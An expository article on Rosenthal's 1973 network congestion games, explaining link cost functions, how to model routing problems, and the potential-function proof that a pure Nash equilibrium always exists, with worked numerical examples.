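# Rosenthal's 1973 network congestion game: players, link costs and the potential function

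## The question Rosenthal answered in 1973

A network congestion game models travellers who share a network of roads. Each traveller picks a path from an origin to a destination, and each road has a cost, usually travel time, that rises with the number of travellers using it. Travellers choose for themselves, and the best path for each depends on the paths the others pick. Robert Rosenthal (1973) asked whether such a game always has a pure-strategy equilibrium, and proved in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* that it does. In such an equilibrium, each traveller takes one definite path, and no traveller could do better by switching alone.

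The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people do. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, rank it among the most closely studied classes of games in algorithmic game theory, the part of the field that deals with computation. Rosenthal's answer matters because games in general have no such guarantee.

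### Games and equilibria

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a strategic game by its players, the actions open to each player, and each player's preferences over action profiles, which are lists with one action for every player. Preferences cover whole profiles because a player's outcome can depend on what others do. For example, a driver who takes a bridge cares how many others take it. Game theorists usually write preferences as numbers, either payoffs, which players want to be large, or costs, which players want to be small and which routing models use.

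In a game where everybody chooses once, a strategy is an action. A strategy is pure if it involves no randomising, so a driver's pure strategies are the paths from their origin to their destination.

The central concept is the Nash equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

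A game can have several equilibria. If two people want to meet at a stadium with three gates and don't care which gate they use, there are three equilibria: both at yellow, both at blue, and both at green. Other games have exactly one, and it may be bad for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to confess. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, each suspect's payoff is the number of years he is free during the next seven. Both get six if neither confesses and one if both do. If only one confesses, he gets seven and the other gets none. Confessing is better whatever the other suspect does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would prefer that neither did. Equilibrium only requires stability, so a traffic pattern in equilibrium can also be slow.

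Equilibrium is also a rather weak notion of stability. Osborne and Rubinstein stress that the concept is static. It identifies profiles that survive any deviation by one person, but it doesn't explain how the players would arrive there or rule out deviations by groups. People also don't always play the equilibrium. In a game called the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a whole number of dollars between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also gives $5 to the other. Undercutting the other person by a dollar always earns more than matching them, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Of some 21,000 game theory students who answered the question online, 22% chose 180 and 43% chose 300. The students may have cared about something besides the dollars, in which case they were playing a different game from the one on paper. The same doubt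 applies to any model that assumes drivers care only about travel time.

### A game with no pure equilibrium

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game with no stable profile of pure strategies. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar; if they differ, player 1 pays player 2. Each cell below gives player 1's gain and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 shows Head | Player 2 shows Tail |
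|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows Head | +$1, −$1 | −$1, +$1 |
| Player 1 shows Tail | −$1, +$1 | +$1, −$1 |

If both players show Head, player 2 loses and would rather show Tail. Once player 2 switches, player 1 loses and would rather show Tail too. Player 2 then wants to go back to Head, and player 1 wants to follow, which returns them to where they began. In each of the four cells, one player wants to switch.

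Randomising changes this. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a profile of such distributions in which no player can improve their expected payoff by changing their own. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, works through the coin game. Let player 1 show Head with probability p and player 2 show Head with probability q. The coins match with probability

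pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(2q − 1).

Player 1 wants this number to be as large as possible. If q is below one half, the term in p is negative, so player 1 does best with p = 0, showing Tail for certain. But player 2 should then show Head for certain, which makes q equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the sides of the coin reversed rules out any q above one half, so q must be one half. Player 1 then wins half the time whatever p is, so every p is optimal. By symmetry, p must also be one half, and p = q = 1/2 is the game's only equilibrium.

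Oddly, neither player has any reason of their own to keep to one half, since every other probability would do just as well. The even split is stable only because the opponent could exploit a departure from it.

Nash proved that a mixed equilibrium exists in every finite game, meaning every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies for each. His proof adjusts mixed strategies by a rule. For each pure strategy, compute its gain: how much better it would do, against the others' present play, than the player's present mixture does, counting the gain as zero if it would do no better. Then reset the probabilities:

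new probability = (old probability + gain) / (1 + sum of all the player's gains).

The rule is continuous and turns any profile of mixed strategies into another. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology, implies that a continuous rule on a set of this shape leaves at least one profile unchanged. In such a profile all the gains are zero, because each player uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mixture as a whole. That strategy has zero gain, so its probability would shrink if any other strategy had a positive gain. No player can then improve by moving to a pure strategy or to another mixture, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its parts. The profile is therefore an equilibrium.

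This argument does not show where the fixed point lies. In matching pennies, the mixed profiles form a square with coordinates p and q. The four pure profiles are its corners, and the equilibrium is at the centre. To prove that every game in a class has an equilibrium at a corner, we need a different kind of argument that uses some special feature of those games.

### Why routes call for a pure equilibrium

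A driver on the way to work takes one route, while a mixed equilibrium assigns probabilities to routes. It is not obvious what a traffic planner could learn about the driver from those probabilities, and game theorists have often been uneasy about mixed equilibria as predictions. The lecture notes *Complexity of Computing Equilibria* (Talwar and Katz-Bassett, 2005) call a pure equilibrium "a much clearer concept than mixed" and easier to justify as an account of what players will do.

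A small example shows why a mixed equilibrium can be unsatisfying. Two drivers travel between the same two towns, which are connected by two identical roads. A driver alone on a road needs 10 minutes, and two drivers on the same road need 20 minutes each. If they take different roads, neither wants to switch, because the trip would then take 20 minutes instead of 10, so this is a pure equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver picks a road by tossing a fair coin every morning. Each then expects to need 15 minutes on either road, so neither can gain by changing the odds. But on half of all mornings they end up on the same road, and either driver would have saved 10 minutes by taking the other one. In the pure equilibrium, neither driver could ever have saved time by switching.

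One can try to defend the mixed equilibrium with an interpretation Osborne notes, in which probabilities stand for shares of a population. Half the people who might fill a player's role always choose Head, half always choose Tail, and chance decides who meets whom, so no individual tosses a coin. This works well for strangers paired at random, but less well for a fixed group of commuters who meet on the same roads every day, because they could learn who goes where and respond to it.

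Mixed equilibria also need a stronger assumption about preferences. Rosenthal followed the usual convention and took the cost of a randomised strategy to be its expected cost. But a driver with a train to catch might prefer a certain 16 minutes to an even chance of 10 or 20, although the gamble is a minute shorter on average. Osborne reports that a significant fraction of experimental subjects, asked to choose between lotteries over millions of dollars, state preferences that no expected payoff could represent. Those choices were hypothetical, and experiments with ordinary stakes find few such violations. However, people may choose differently when millions are at stake, so the two findings do not conflict, and Osborne considers the evidence against expected payoffs at least suggestive. A pure equilibrium avoids the issue because a driver only has to compare definite travel times to check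 it.

The case for pure equilibria has a weakness, though. The two-road example has two of them, which differ only in which driver takes which road, and drivers who cannot communicate have no obvious way to settle on the same one. Nash also proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. In this example, each driver tosses a coin, which may better describe two strangers on their first morning. But once the drivers have found a pure equilibrium, the pattern can last.

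### Two papers and a later name

Before 1973, researchers who studied traffic equilibrium mostly treated traffic as a divisible fluid. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten did so in a 1956 book. In *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) credit them with pioneering the use of a potential function for traffic. Rosenthal, then at Northwestern University, objected that the fluid picture is hard to interpret when each traveller is indivisible. He instead treated the travellers as players and their paths as pure strategies.

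Rosenthal distinguished randomising between roads from dividing a car among them. In the two-road example, if each driver could send half a car down each road, each road would carry the equivalent of one car and take 10 minutes. Two drivers tossing coins also put one car on each road on average, but each expects to spend 15 minutes because half the time they choose the same road and take 20. Nash's theorem gives probabilities, so it does not provide the fractional flows of the older traffic models, nor do those models provide a mixed equilibrium.

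*The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* appeared in the journal *Networks*. In it Rosenthal noted that games in general are sure to have an equilibrium only if players can randomise their strategies. He then proved that games on road networks always have a pure Nash equilibrium, which one can find by minimising a certain sum over the network's links (he called them "arcs"). He described the result as "somewhat surprising". The theorem depends on each player controlling only one vehicle. Rosenthal gave a small network that, like matching pennies, has no pure equilibrium when a single dispatcher controls two vehicles and wants to minimise their combined cost.

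In another 1973 paper, *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, published in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, Rosenthal dropped the network. Players choose sets of what he called "primary factors", and the cost of each factor depends only on how many players use it. Road traffic is one case, with links as the factors and a path as a set of links. In his other example, firms choose among production processes that use shared factors, and what a firm pays for a factor depends on how many firms use it. The generalisation shows that the result holds whether or not the links a player uses form a path, as long as the cost of each link depends only on how many players use it.

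Rosenthal uses neither "congestion game" nor "potential function" in the two papers. In the *Networks* paper, he describes the class as "games derived from network equilibrium models". He doesn't name the sum to be minimised, and only marks the problem that contains it with an asterisk.

More than twenty years later, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the term "potential game" in *Potential Games* (1996) for any game in which a single function tracks the gains and losses of whichever player moves. They worked out the general theory and credited Rosenthal with the first use of a potential for games in strategic form, in which players choose once and simultaneously. According to Kukushkin (2016), in *A universal construction generating potential games*, Rosenthal's games were the main example they had in mind. Monderer and Shapley showed that every congestion game has such a function,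 which Kukushkin regards as already implicit in Rosenthal's reasoning, and proved conversely that any finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game.

The term "congestion game" now covers the general class, in which players may share any resources, not just roads. A "network congestion game" is the narrower case in which every player's strategies are paths in a common network, as Anagnostides and colleagues describe it.

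## Writing a routing problem as a network congestion game

Before applying Rosenthal's theorem to a routing problem, a modeller has to write the problem as a network congestion game and work out what each player pays. This takes six steps:

1. Draw the network as points joined by links. Every link has a direction, so a two-way road becomes two links.
2. List the players, and give each one an origin and a destination.
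3. List each player's feasible paths, which are the routes that follow the links' directions from the origin to the destination without visiting any point twice.
4. Give each link e a table of costs c_e(1), c_e(2), ..., c_e(n), where n is the number of players. The entry c_e(k) is what each user of the link pays when k players use it.
5. Once every player has chosen a path, count the players on each link. This number is the link's load, x_e.
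6. Look up each link's cost at its load, and add up the costs along each player's path.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give a small example. Three players, A, B and C, all travel from S to T through a network with two intermediate points, X and Y. These are the costs per user:

| Link | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
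| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each player can take S–X–T, S–Y–T or S–X–Y–T. Suppose A takes S–X–Y–T, B takes S–X–T and C takes S–Y–T. The links from S to X and from Y to T then have two users each, and the other three links have one each. A's cost is 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, B's is 3 + 2 = 5, and C's is 4 + 5 = 9.

C can do better by switching to B's path. The link from S to X would then have three users and cost 5, and the link from X to T would have two users and cost 3. C's total cost would fall from 9 to 8, so these choices are not an equilibrium. C has to read the tables at the loads after the move. At the old loads the path seems to cost only 5, but that leaves out the congestion C would add.

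The tables also describe a game very compactly. Here 15 numbers determine the costs of three players in all 27 combinations of paths. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of players. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives an example with 100 vehicles on a network of four points and six links. Forty vehicles have four paths to choose from and sixty have two, which makes 4^40 × 2^60 combinations, a number with 43 digits. Tables for the six links need only 600 entries.

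Their example also shows why links need a direction. When the vehicles spread evenly over their paths, 40 of them drive from point 2 to point 3 and 10 drive the other way. Both directions have the cost function 10 + k, but each has its own load, so the cost is 50 from point 2 to point 3 and 20 from point 3 to point 2.

### The formal definition

A network congestion game consists of:

- a directed network with a finite set E of links;
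- n players, where player i has an origin, a destination and a non-empty set P_i of paths from one to the other;
- a link cost function c_e for each link e, which assigns a number c_e(k) to every k from 1 to n.

A path choice profile s = (s_1, ..., s_n) lists every player's chosen path. The load x_e(s) is the number of players whose path contains e. Player i's cost is

C_i(s) = sum of c_e(x_e(s)) over the links e in s_i.

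If player i alone switches from s_i to another path p, the load stays the same on any link that belongs to both paths and rises by one on any link that belongs only to p. The condition for a pure Nash equilibrium is therefore

C_i(s) ≤ [sum of c_e(x_e(s)) over links in both p and s_i] + [sum of c_e(x_e(s) + 1) over links in p but not in s_i]

for every player i and every path p in P_i.

Anagnostides and colleagues restrict the players to simple paths, which visit no point twice, so the number of possible paths is finite. When no link has a negative cost, this restriction leaves no player worse off, because removing a loop from a route never increases its cost.

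### Four conditions to check

Each player sends one indivisible unit along one path. A commuter in a car fits this description, but a haulage firm that routes five lorries to minimise their combined time does not. Five lorry drivers who each choose their own route would count as five players. All units must be the same size. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, use the term "weighted congestion game" for a game in which players have different weights and a link's load is the total weight on it. If every player sends the same amount, say three units, the modeller can treat that amount as one unit and adjust the cost tables.

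**A link's cost must depend only on the number of users**, not on who they are or how busy other links are. A steep road where one lorry causes as much delay as four cars breaks this condition. So does a junction where drivers turning across oncoming traffic wait longer when the opposite lane is full. Redrawing the network sometimes solves the problem. If two roads merge at a traffic light and the delay comes from their shared queue, the modeller can draw the light as a separate link that both streams cross, so that the delay depends only on that link's own load.

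**All users of a link have the same cost.** A toll discount for residents breaks this condition, even if the toll does not depend on traffic. A slow lorry that delays everyone equally does not break it, though it does break the condition that cost depends only on the number of users. Gairing and colleagues describe games, introduced by Igal Milchtaich, in which each player has their own cost function for each resource. Rules that let some users go ahead of others also need a different model, such as the one in *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024).

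Some differences between players are allowed, however. If time is the only cost and Ann minds a lost minute twice as much as Ben does, the modeller can enter minutes for both, because doubling all of Ann's costs would not change which path she prefers. If there are also tolls, Ann and Ben weigh money against time differently, and one cost table no longer works for both. A link can also have a personal cost if only one player can use it, such as the road out of that player's garage.

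**A path's cost is the sum of its links' costs.** Travel time, distance and ordinary tolls add up in this way. Boyles and colleagues point out that the scenic quality of a trip, however, need not be the sum of the scenic qualities of its parts. The condition also fails when only the worst link matters, as in the games Àlvarez and Francès study, where each player tries to minimize congestion on the most congested link of their path. These games differ from Rosenthal's, but could suit a data transfer whose speed depends on its slowest connection.

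### Choosing the link costs

Rosenthal assumed that link costs are nonnegative and nondecreasing, so an extra user may leave the cost unchanged but never lowers it. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, considers these assumptions reasonable for any cost that only grows with congestion, such as delay. Most models use one of a few standard forms:

| Form | c_e(k) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | b | 10 |
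| Linear | a·k | 10k |
| Affine | a·k + b | k/20 + 15 |
| Polynomial | a_0 + a_1·k + ... + a_d·k^d | k² |
| Bureau of Public Roads | t·(1 + 0.15·(k/u)^4) | t = 10, u = 2,000 |

*Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) requires the coefficients of a polynomial cost to be nonnegative, so the cost never falls as the load rises. Constant and linear costs are special cases of affine costs, which are polynomials of degree at most one. A model can mix these forms. For example, *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) combines links of constant cost with links whose cost depends on their load and capacity.

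A link cost doesn't need a formula, since the game only uses its values at whole numbers. In his example with a dispatcher, Rosenthal listed the cost of one link as 0 for one vehicle, 6 for two and 7 for three.

The most common choice in traffic engineering is the Bureau of Public Roads function, named after the American agency that published it in 1964. In this function, t is the travel time on an empty road and u measures the road's capacity. With t = 10 minutes and u = 2,000 vehicles, the trip takes about 10.1 minutes when 1,000 vehicles use the road, 11.5 minutes at 2,000 and 34 minutes at 4,000. The function is a polynomial of degree four, so it is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. It is also defined for loads above capacity, which Boyles and colleagues interpret as the number of vehicles that want to use the road, with the wait in the resulting queue included in the travel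 time.

They also warn that modellers often use this function's usual constants, 0.15 and 4, with the wrong measure of capacity. The constants are meant for an older measure called practical capacity, which is about 80% of what engineers now mean by capacity. Using the modern figure underestimates congestion. On a road loaded to its modern capacity, the formula then adds 15% to the travel time when it should add about 37%. The capacity must also cover the same period as the load. If a road can carry 2,200 vehicles an hour and the model covers a three-hour peak, the starting capacity is 6,600 vehicles.

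### When the shape of the costs matters

Rosenthal noted that his proof does not assume that costs are nonnegative or nondecreasing. His theorem therefore also covers negative costs and links whose cost falls as more people use them, as when k players split a fixed charge F equally and each pays F/k. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, 2011) uses negative costs to represent links that an authority wants people to take.

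Several later results do depend on the shape of the costs. Fabrikant and colleagues give a fast method for finding an equilibrium when all players share one origin and one destination. It replaces each link with n copies that hold one player each and cost c_e(1), ..., c_e(n), then finds the minimum-cost way to route all the players. If costs are nondecreasing, a minimum-cost solution can fill the copies in order. But if a link costs 10 for one user and 4 each for two, a lone user would take the copy that costs 4, although the true cost is 10.

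Bilò and colleagues found a similar divide when they looked for a profile that minimises Rosenthal's sum. If each player uses only one resource, an algorithm can find such a profile efficiently when costs are nondecreasing. When costs are nonincreasing, the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works, even if every player has just two options and all resources have the same cost function.

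Whether costs are positive or negative affects how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut their cost by more than a chosen percentage. Magniez and colleagues studied games in which all players have the same strategies and one extra user can change a link's cost only by a limited factor. If all costs are positive or all are negative, players reach an approximate equilibrium fairly quickly by making moves that cut their costs enough. If the signs are mixed, finding one can be as hard as finding an exact equilibrium in congestion games generally.

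Work on how much equilibria cost the players as a group often needs a further assumption about link costs. The bounds in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) apply to costs that are convex as well as nonnegative and nondecreasing. Convexity means that each extra user raises the cost per user by at least as much as the previous one did. Every form in the table above is convex, but Rosenthal's list of 0, 6 and 7 is not, because the second vehicle adds 6 and the third adds only 1.

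### Rosenthal's six-link example

Rosenthal's 1973 paper contains an example small enough to work out in full. Player 1 travels from A to B, and player 2 travels from A to C. Two links leave A, and each leads to an intermediate point from which a player can continue to either destination. The intermediate points are P and Q in this table:

| Link | From | To | Cost per user at load k |
|---|---|---|---|
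| 1 | A | P | k² |
| 2 | A | Q | k² |
| 3 | P | B | 0 |
| 4 | Q | B | 0 |
| 5 | P | C | 0 |
| 6 | Q | C | 1 |

Player 1 can take links {1,3} or {2,4}, and player 2 can take {1,5} or {2,6}. The only links they can share are 1 and 2. Each of these has a cost of 1 for a player who uses it alone, and 4 for each player if both use it.

If both players go through P, link 1 has a load of 2. Each player has a cost of 4 there and 0 afterwards, so their total costs are (4, 4), with player 1's cost first. If player 1 goes through P and player 2 through Q, each has a cost of 1 on the link out of A. Player 2 also has a cost of 1 on link 6, which gives (1, 2). If player 1 goes through Q and player 2 through P, each has a cost of 1 on the link out of A and 0 afterwards, which gives (1, 1). If both go through Q, each has a cost of 4 on link 2 and player 2 has a further cost of 1 on link 6, which gives (4,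 5).

| | Player 2 takes {1,5} | Player 2 takes {2,6} |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes {1,3} | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes {2,4} | 1, 1 | 4, 5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, with costs (1, 2) and (1, 1). In both, the players leave A by different links, and a player who switched would join the other and have a cost of at least 4. When they leave by the same link, either player gains by switching. Player 2 would prefer the equilibrium with costs (1, 1), but cannot move the game there alone from the other equilibrium. Rosenthal used the example to show that an equilibrium need not minimise his sum, which is 3 at the equilibrium with costs (1, 2) and 2 at the other.

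### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to enter a link's total cost in the table instead of its cost per user. In Rosenthal's example, when two players use link 1, each has a cost of 4, for a total of 8. Entering 8 would still give the same two equilibria, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

In other games, entering a road's total cost as its cost per user changes the answer. Suppose two drivers can choose between a main road, which takes 10 minutes for one driver and 12 minutes each for two, and a back road that always takes 15. Both drivers should take the main road, since 12 is less than 15. If the modeller enters the total of 24 minutes as the cost per user, the main road appears slower than the back road when both drivers use it, and the model wrongly puts one driver on the back road. Traffic data often come as totals, such as vehicle-hours spent on a road, and the modeller has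 to divide these by the number of users.

Another mistake is to use the model for costs that depend on arrival order or timing. Suppose a toll booth serves one car a minute and three cars arrive together. The drivers wait 0, 1 and 2 minutes, so no single number c_e(3) is right for all of them. The average wait, (k − 1)/2 minutes for k cars, is a sensible value for c_e(k) if the order is random each day and the drivers care about their average wait. It is wrong if one driver lives next to the booth and always gets there first, because that driver never waits.

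The model ignores when players use a link, which can make its loads misleading even without a queue. If one car crosses a bridge at seven and another at nine, the model gives the bridge a load of 2, although the cars never meet. Drawing a separate copy of the bridge for each quarter of an hour would separate these cars, but congestion earlier in the trip can delay a driver and move them to a different copy. The load on each copy then depends on delays elsewhere as well as on the paths the players chose, so the game no longer fits the definition.

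Boyles and colleagues therefore treat models like this one as static. Static models assume that traffic stays fairly steady over the period being modelled, which is hard to believe for a whole day but more plausible for a peak period. The period ought also to last at least as long as most of the trips. Dynamic models, which follow traffic through time, can be more accurate, but they are harder to calibrate and more sensitive to errors in their data.

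## Building the potential function and proving that it works

Rosenthal's theorem rests on a single number, which anyone can compute from the loads on the links. For each link, add up the cost per user at a load of 1, at a load of 2, and so on up to the link's current load. Then add up the results for all the links:

Φ(s) = sum over links e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(x_e(s))].

This is the Rosenthal potential. A link that nobody uses contributes nothing to it.

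In the three-player network of Fabrikant and colleagues, A uses the route S–X–Y–T, B uses S–X–T and C uses S–Y–T. The link S–X has two users. Its cost is 2 with one user and 3 per user with two, so it contributes 2 + 3 = 5 to the potential. The link Y–T also has two users and contributes 1 + 5 = 6. The links S–Y, X–Y and X–T have one user each and contribute 4, 1 and 2. The potential is therefore 18, while the players' costs of 9, 5 and 9 add up to 23.

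When a link has many users, a formula can often replace the term-by-term sum. A link with affine cost a·k + b and x users contributes a·x(x + 1)/2 + b·x to the potential. For example, if 40 vehicles use a link that costs 10 + k, it contributes 820 + 400 = 1,220.

### Charging players as they arrive

We can picture the sum by adding players to an empty network one at a time. Each player is assigned the cost of every link on their path at the load just after they join, and this amount stays fixed when others join later. A link with three users then contributes c_e(1) + c_e(2) + c_e(3), and the contributions of all links add up to Φ.

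In the three-player example, what each player pays depends on the order of arrival, but the sum does not:

| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays | C pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

The sum stays the same because each link contributes the same list of costs whatever order the players arrive in. The last player to arrive always incurs their true cost in the game, since everybody else is already on the network. That cost is 9 for C in the first row, 5 for B in the second and 9 for A in the third.

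The arrivals are only a way to think about the formula. In the game itself, nobody arrives first.

Total cost counts the final link cost once for each user, so a link with x_e users contributes x_e times c_e(x_e). The link from S to X contributes 3 + 3 = 6 to total cost but only 2 + 3 = 5 to the potential, which counts each user's cost on arrival. When costs are nondecreasing, no user's cost on arrival exceeds the final cost, so the potential is at most the total cost. The inequality reverses when costs fall with use. For example, if three players split a fixed charge of 12 equally, their total cost is 12, but the potential is 12 + 6 + 4 = 22.

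Total cost can't replace the potential in this proof, because it doesn't always fall when a player switches paths to lower their own cost. When C switches to B's path, C saves 1. A's cost falls from 9 to 7, because A no longer shares the link from Y to T, and B's rises from 5 to 8. Total cost stays at 23, while the potential falls from 18 to 17, exactly the amount C saves.

A little algebra explains the difference. When a player becomes the x-th user of a link, total cost rises by

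c_e(x) + (x − 1)·[c_e(x) − c_e(x − 1)].

The first term is the new user's own cost. The second is the extra cost for the x − 1 players already using the link, which a self-interested player ignores. The potential rises only by the first term.

### The proof, link by link

The claim to prove is that whenever one player i switches path and the others stay put, the potential changes by exactly as much as player i's cost:

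Φ(s') − Φ(s) = C_i(s') − C_i(s),

where s is the profile before the switch and s' the profile after it. A function with this property is an exact potential, and a game that has one is an exact potential game.

Every link in the network falls into one row of this table, where x_e is the load before the switch:

| The link is on | Load after the switch | Change in Φ | Change in what player i pays on it |
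|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths | x_e | 0 | 0 |
| Neither path | x_e | 0 | 0 |
| The old path only | x_e − 1 | −c_e(x_e) | −c_e(x_e) |
| The new path only | x_e + 1 | +c_e(x_e + 1) | +c_e(x_e + 1) |

If both paths contain a link, player i uses it before and after the move, so its load and cost stay the same. On a link that player i leaves, the load drops by one and the sum c_e(1) + ... + c_e(x_e) loses its last term, which was player i's cost on that link. On a link that player i joins, the sum gains the term c_e(x_e + 1), which is player i's new cost there. The last two columns are equal in every row, so summing them over all links proves the claim.

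For example, suppose A switches from S–X–Y–T to S–X–T while B and C stay on S–X–T and S–Y–T. The link from S to X is on both of A's paths, so A's cost there doesn't change. A leaves the link from X to Y, which cost 1, and the link from Y to T, which cost 5. A joins the link from X to T as its second user, at a cost of 3. A's total cost changes by 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, from 9 to 6, and the potential also falls by 3, from 18 to 15.

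There are finitely many path choice profiles, so at least one of them has the lowest potential. If a player could lower their own cost by switching paths from such a profile, the switch would lower the potential by the same amount, which is impossible because the potential is already at its minimum. No player can therefore gain by switching, so the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium.

The table doesn't involve comparing one cost with another, so the theorem also covers negative costs and costs that fall as a link gets more users. But if a link's cost depended on who used it, the last term of the link's sum might not equal the departing player's cost.

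### Rosenthal's own argument

Rosenthal did not write the result as an equation between two changes. He set up a minimisation problem and showed that every solution to it is an equilibrium. His variables record who uses which link: x_ik is 1 if individual i uses link k, and 0 if not. Adding these up over the individuals gives the load x_k. The problem is to choose the variables so as to minimise

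sum over links k of [c_k(0) + c_k(1) + ... + c_k(x_k)],

subject to conservation of flow for each individual at each point of the network. In other words, a traveller has to set out from their origin, end up at their destination, and leave every point in between as often as they enter it. The problem closely resembles the one that earlier researchers had solved for divisible traffic, with a sum in place of an integral.

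His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a certain choice of the variables solves the problem but is not an equilibrium. Then some individual j, who takes path p, could reduce their cost by switching to another path q. (It is enough to consider definite paths, since a randomised choice can't beat the best path in the mixture.) Links on both paths cost j the same either way, so the saving has to come from the others:

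[sum of c_k(x_k + 1) over links only in q] < [sum of c_k(x_k) over links only in p].

Changing j's variables to match path q still satisfies all the constraints. The change adds the left-hand side of the inequality to the quantity being minimised and subtracts the right-hand side, so the quantity falls. This contradicts the assumption that the original values minimised it.

Rosenthal's sum starts at a load of 0, so it includes c_k(0), a cost that no player ever incurs. These extra terms add the same constant to the sum in every profile, so they don't affect which profile minimises it.

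The flow constraints allow a traveller's path to come with a separate loop elsewhere in the network, because a loop enters each of its points as often as it leaves. Deleting such a loop never raises the sum if costs are nonnegative, but if costs can be negative, the loop might lower the sum and so appear in the solution, even though it is not part of any route from the origin to the destination. The theorem still holds in that case, because minimising directly over lists of paths excludes separate loops.

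The argument is about profiles that minimise the sum, but its main calculation works at any profile, so it also proves that every improvement step lowers the potential.

### A proof by reordering the players

Fabrikant and colleagues proved the same property by adding up the potential in a different order. Number the players from 1 to n and let them arrive in that order, each paying the price on arrival. Adding up the payments player by player, instead of link by link, gives

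Φ(s) = sum over players i of [sum over links e in s_i of c_e(number of players among 1, ..., i who use e)].

The numbering is arbitrary, so we can let the player who wants to switch be number n. The other players' terms in the sum are calculated before player n is added, so they don't depend on player n's path. Everyone else is already on the network when player n is added, so the last term is player n's true cost, C_n(s). When player n switches path, only this term changes, so the potential changes by the same amount as player n's cost.

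This proof is shorter than the link-by-link one, and it leads to a useful formula. Since any player can be last,

C_i(s) = Φ(s) − Φ(s without player i).

The last term is the potential of the network with player i removed and everyone else on the same paths. A player's cost is therefore the amount by which their presence raises the potential. In the three-player example, removing A leaves B and C with no link in common. The potential is then 4 + 5 = 9, and A's cost is 18 − 9 = 9, as expected.

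The proof also shows why all players have to be the same size. Suppose a lorry adds two units to a link's load, a car adds one, and the cost to each equals the load. If the car arrives first, its cost is 1 and the lorry's is 3, for a sum of 4. If the lorry arrives first, its cost is 2 and the car's is 3, for a sum of 5. The sum depends on the order of arrival, so it does not assign one value to each profile. Such a game might still have a potential of another form, but this construction does not provide it.

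### Checking the six-link example

In Rosenthal's six-link example, using link 1 or link 2 costs a player 1 alone and 4 when two players share the link, so a shared link contributes 1 + 4 = 5 to the potential. Link 6 adds 1 when player 2 uses it, and the other links add nothing.

If both players leave by link 1, the potential is 5. If player 1 takes link 1 and player 2 takes links 2 and 6, it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If player 1 takes link 2 and player 2 takes link 1, it is 1 + 1 = 2. If both leave by link 2, it is 5 + 1 = 6.

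| | Player 2 takes {1,5} | Player 2 takes {2,6} |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes {1,3} | 5 | 3 |
| Player 1 takes {2,4} | 2 | 6 |

Only four pairs of profiles differ in a single player's path. For each pair, the mover's cost and the potential change as follows:

| Move | Mover's cost | Potential | Both change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from {1,3} to {2,4}, player 2 on {1,5} | 4 to 1 | 5 to 2 | −3 |
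| Player 1 from {1,3} to {2,4}, player 2 on {2,6} | 1 to 4 | 3 to 6 | +3 |
| Player 2 from {1,5} to {2,6}, player 1 on {1,3} | 4 to 2 | 5 to 3 | −2 |
| Player 2 from {1,5} to {2,6}, player 1 on {2,4} | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | +4 |

Reversing a move reverses the sign of both changes, so the check covers every switch by a single player. Total cost would fail the same check. If both players leave by link 1 and player 1 then switches to link 2, total cost falls by 6, from 8 to 2, but player 1's own cost falls by only 3.

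A check like this helps catch mistakes in a model. Suppose a modeller computes the potential from the link tables and the players' costs from their paths. If one player's move changes the potential and that player's cost by different amounts, either the arithmetic is wrong or the game does not meet the definition.

### Why there is only one exact potential

Adding a constant to every value of Φ gives another exact potential, because the differences between profiles stay the same. Monderer and Shapley showed that any two exact potentials of the same game differ by a constant.

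To see why, suppose Φ and Ψ are both exact potentials for the same game, and let D = Φ − Ψ. When one player switches paths, Φ and Ψ both change by that player's change in cost, so D does not change. We can get from any profile s to any other profile t by switching player 1 from s_1 to t_1, then player 2 from s_2 to t_2, and so on. D stays the same at each switch, whether or not the switch benefits anyone, so D(s) = D(t). Therefore D is constant.

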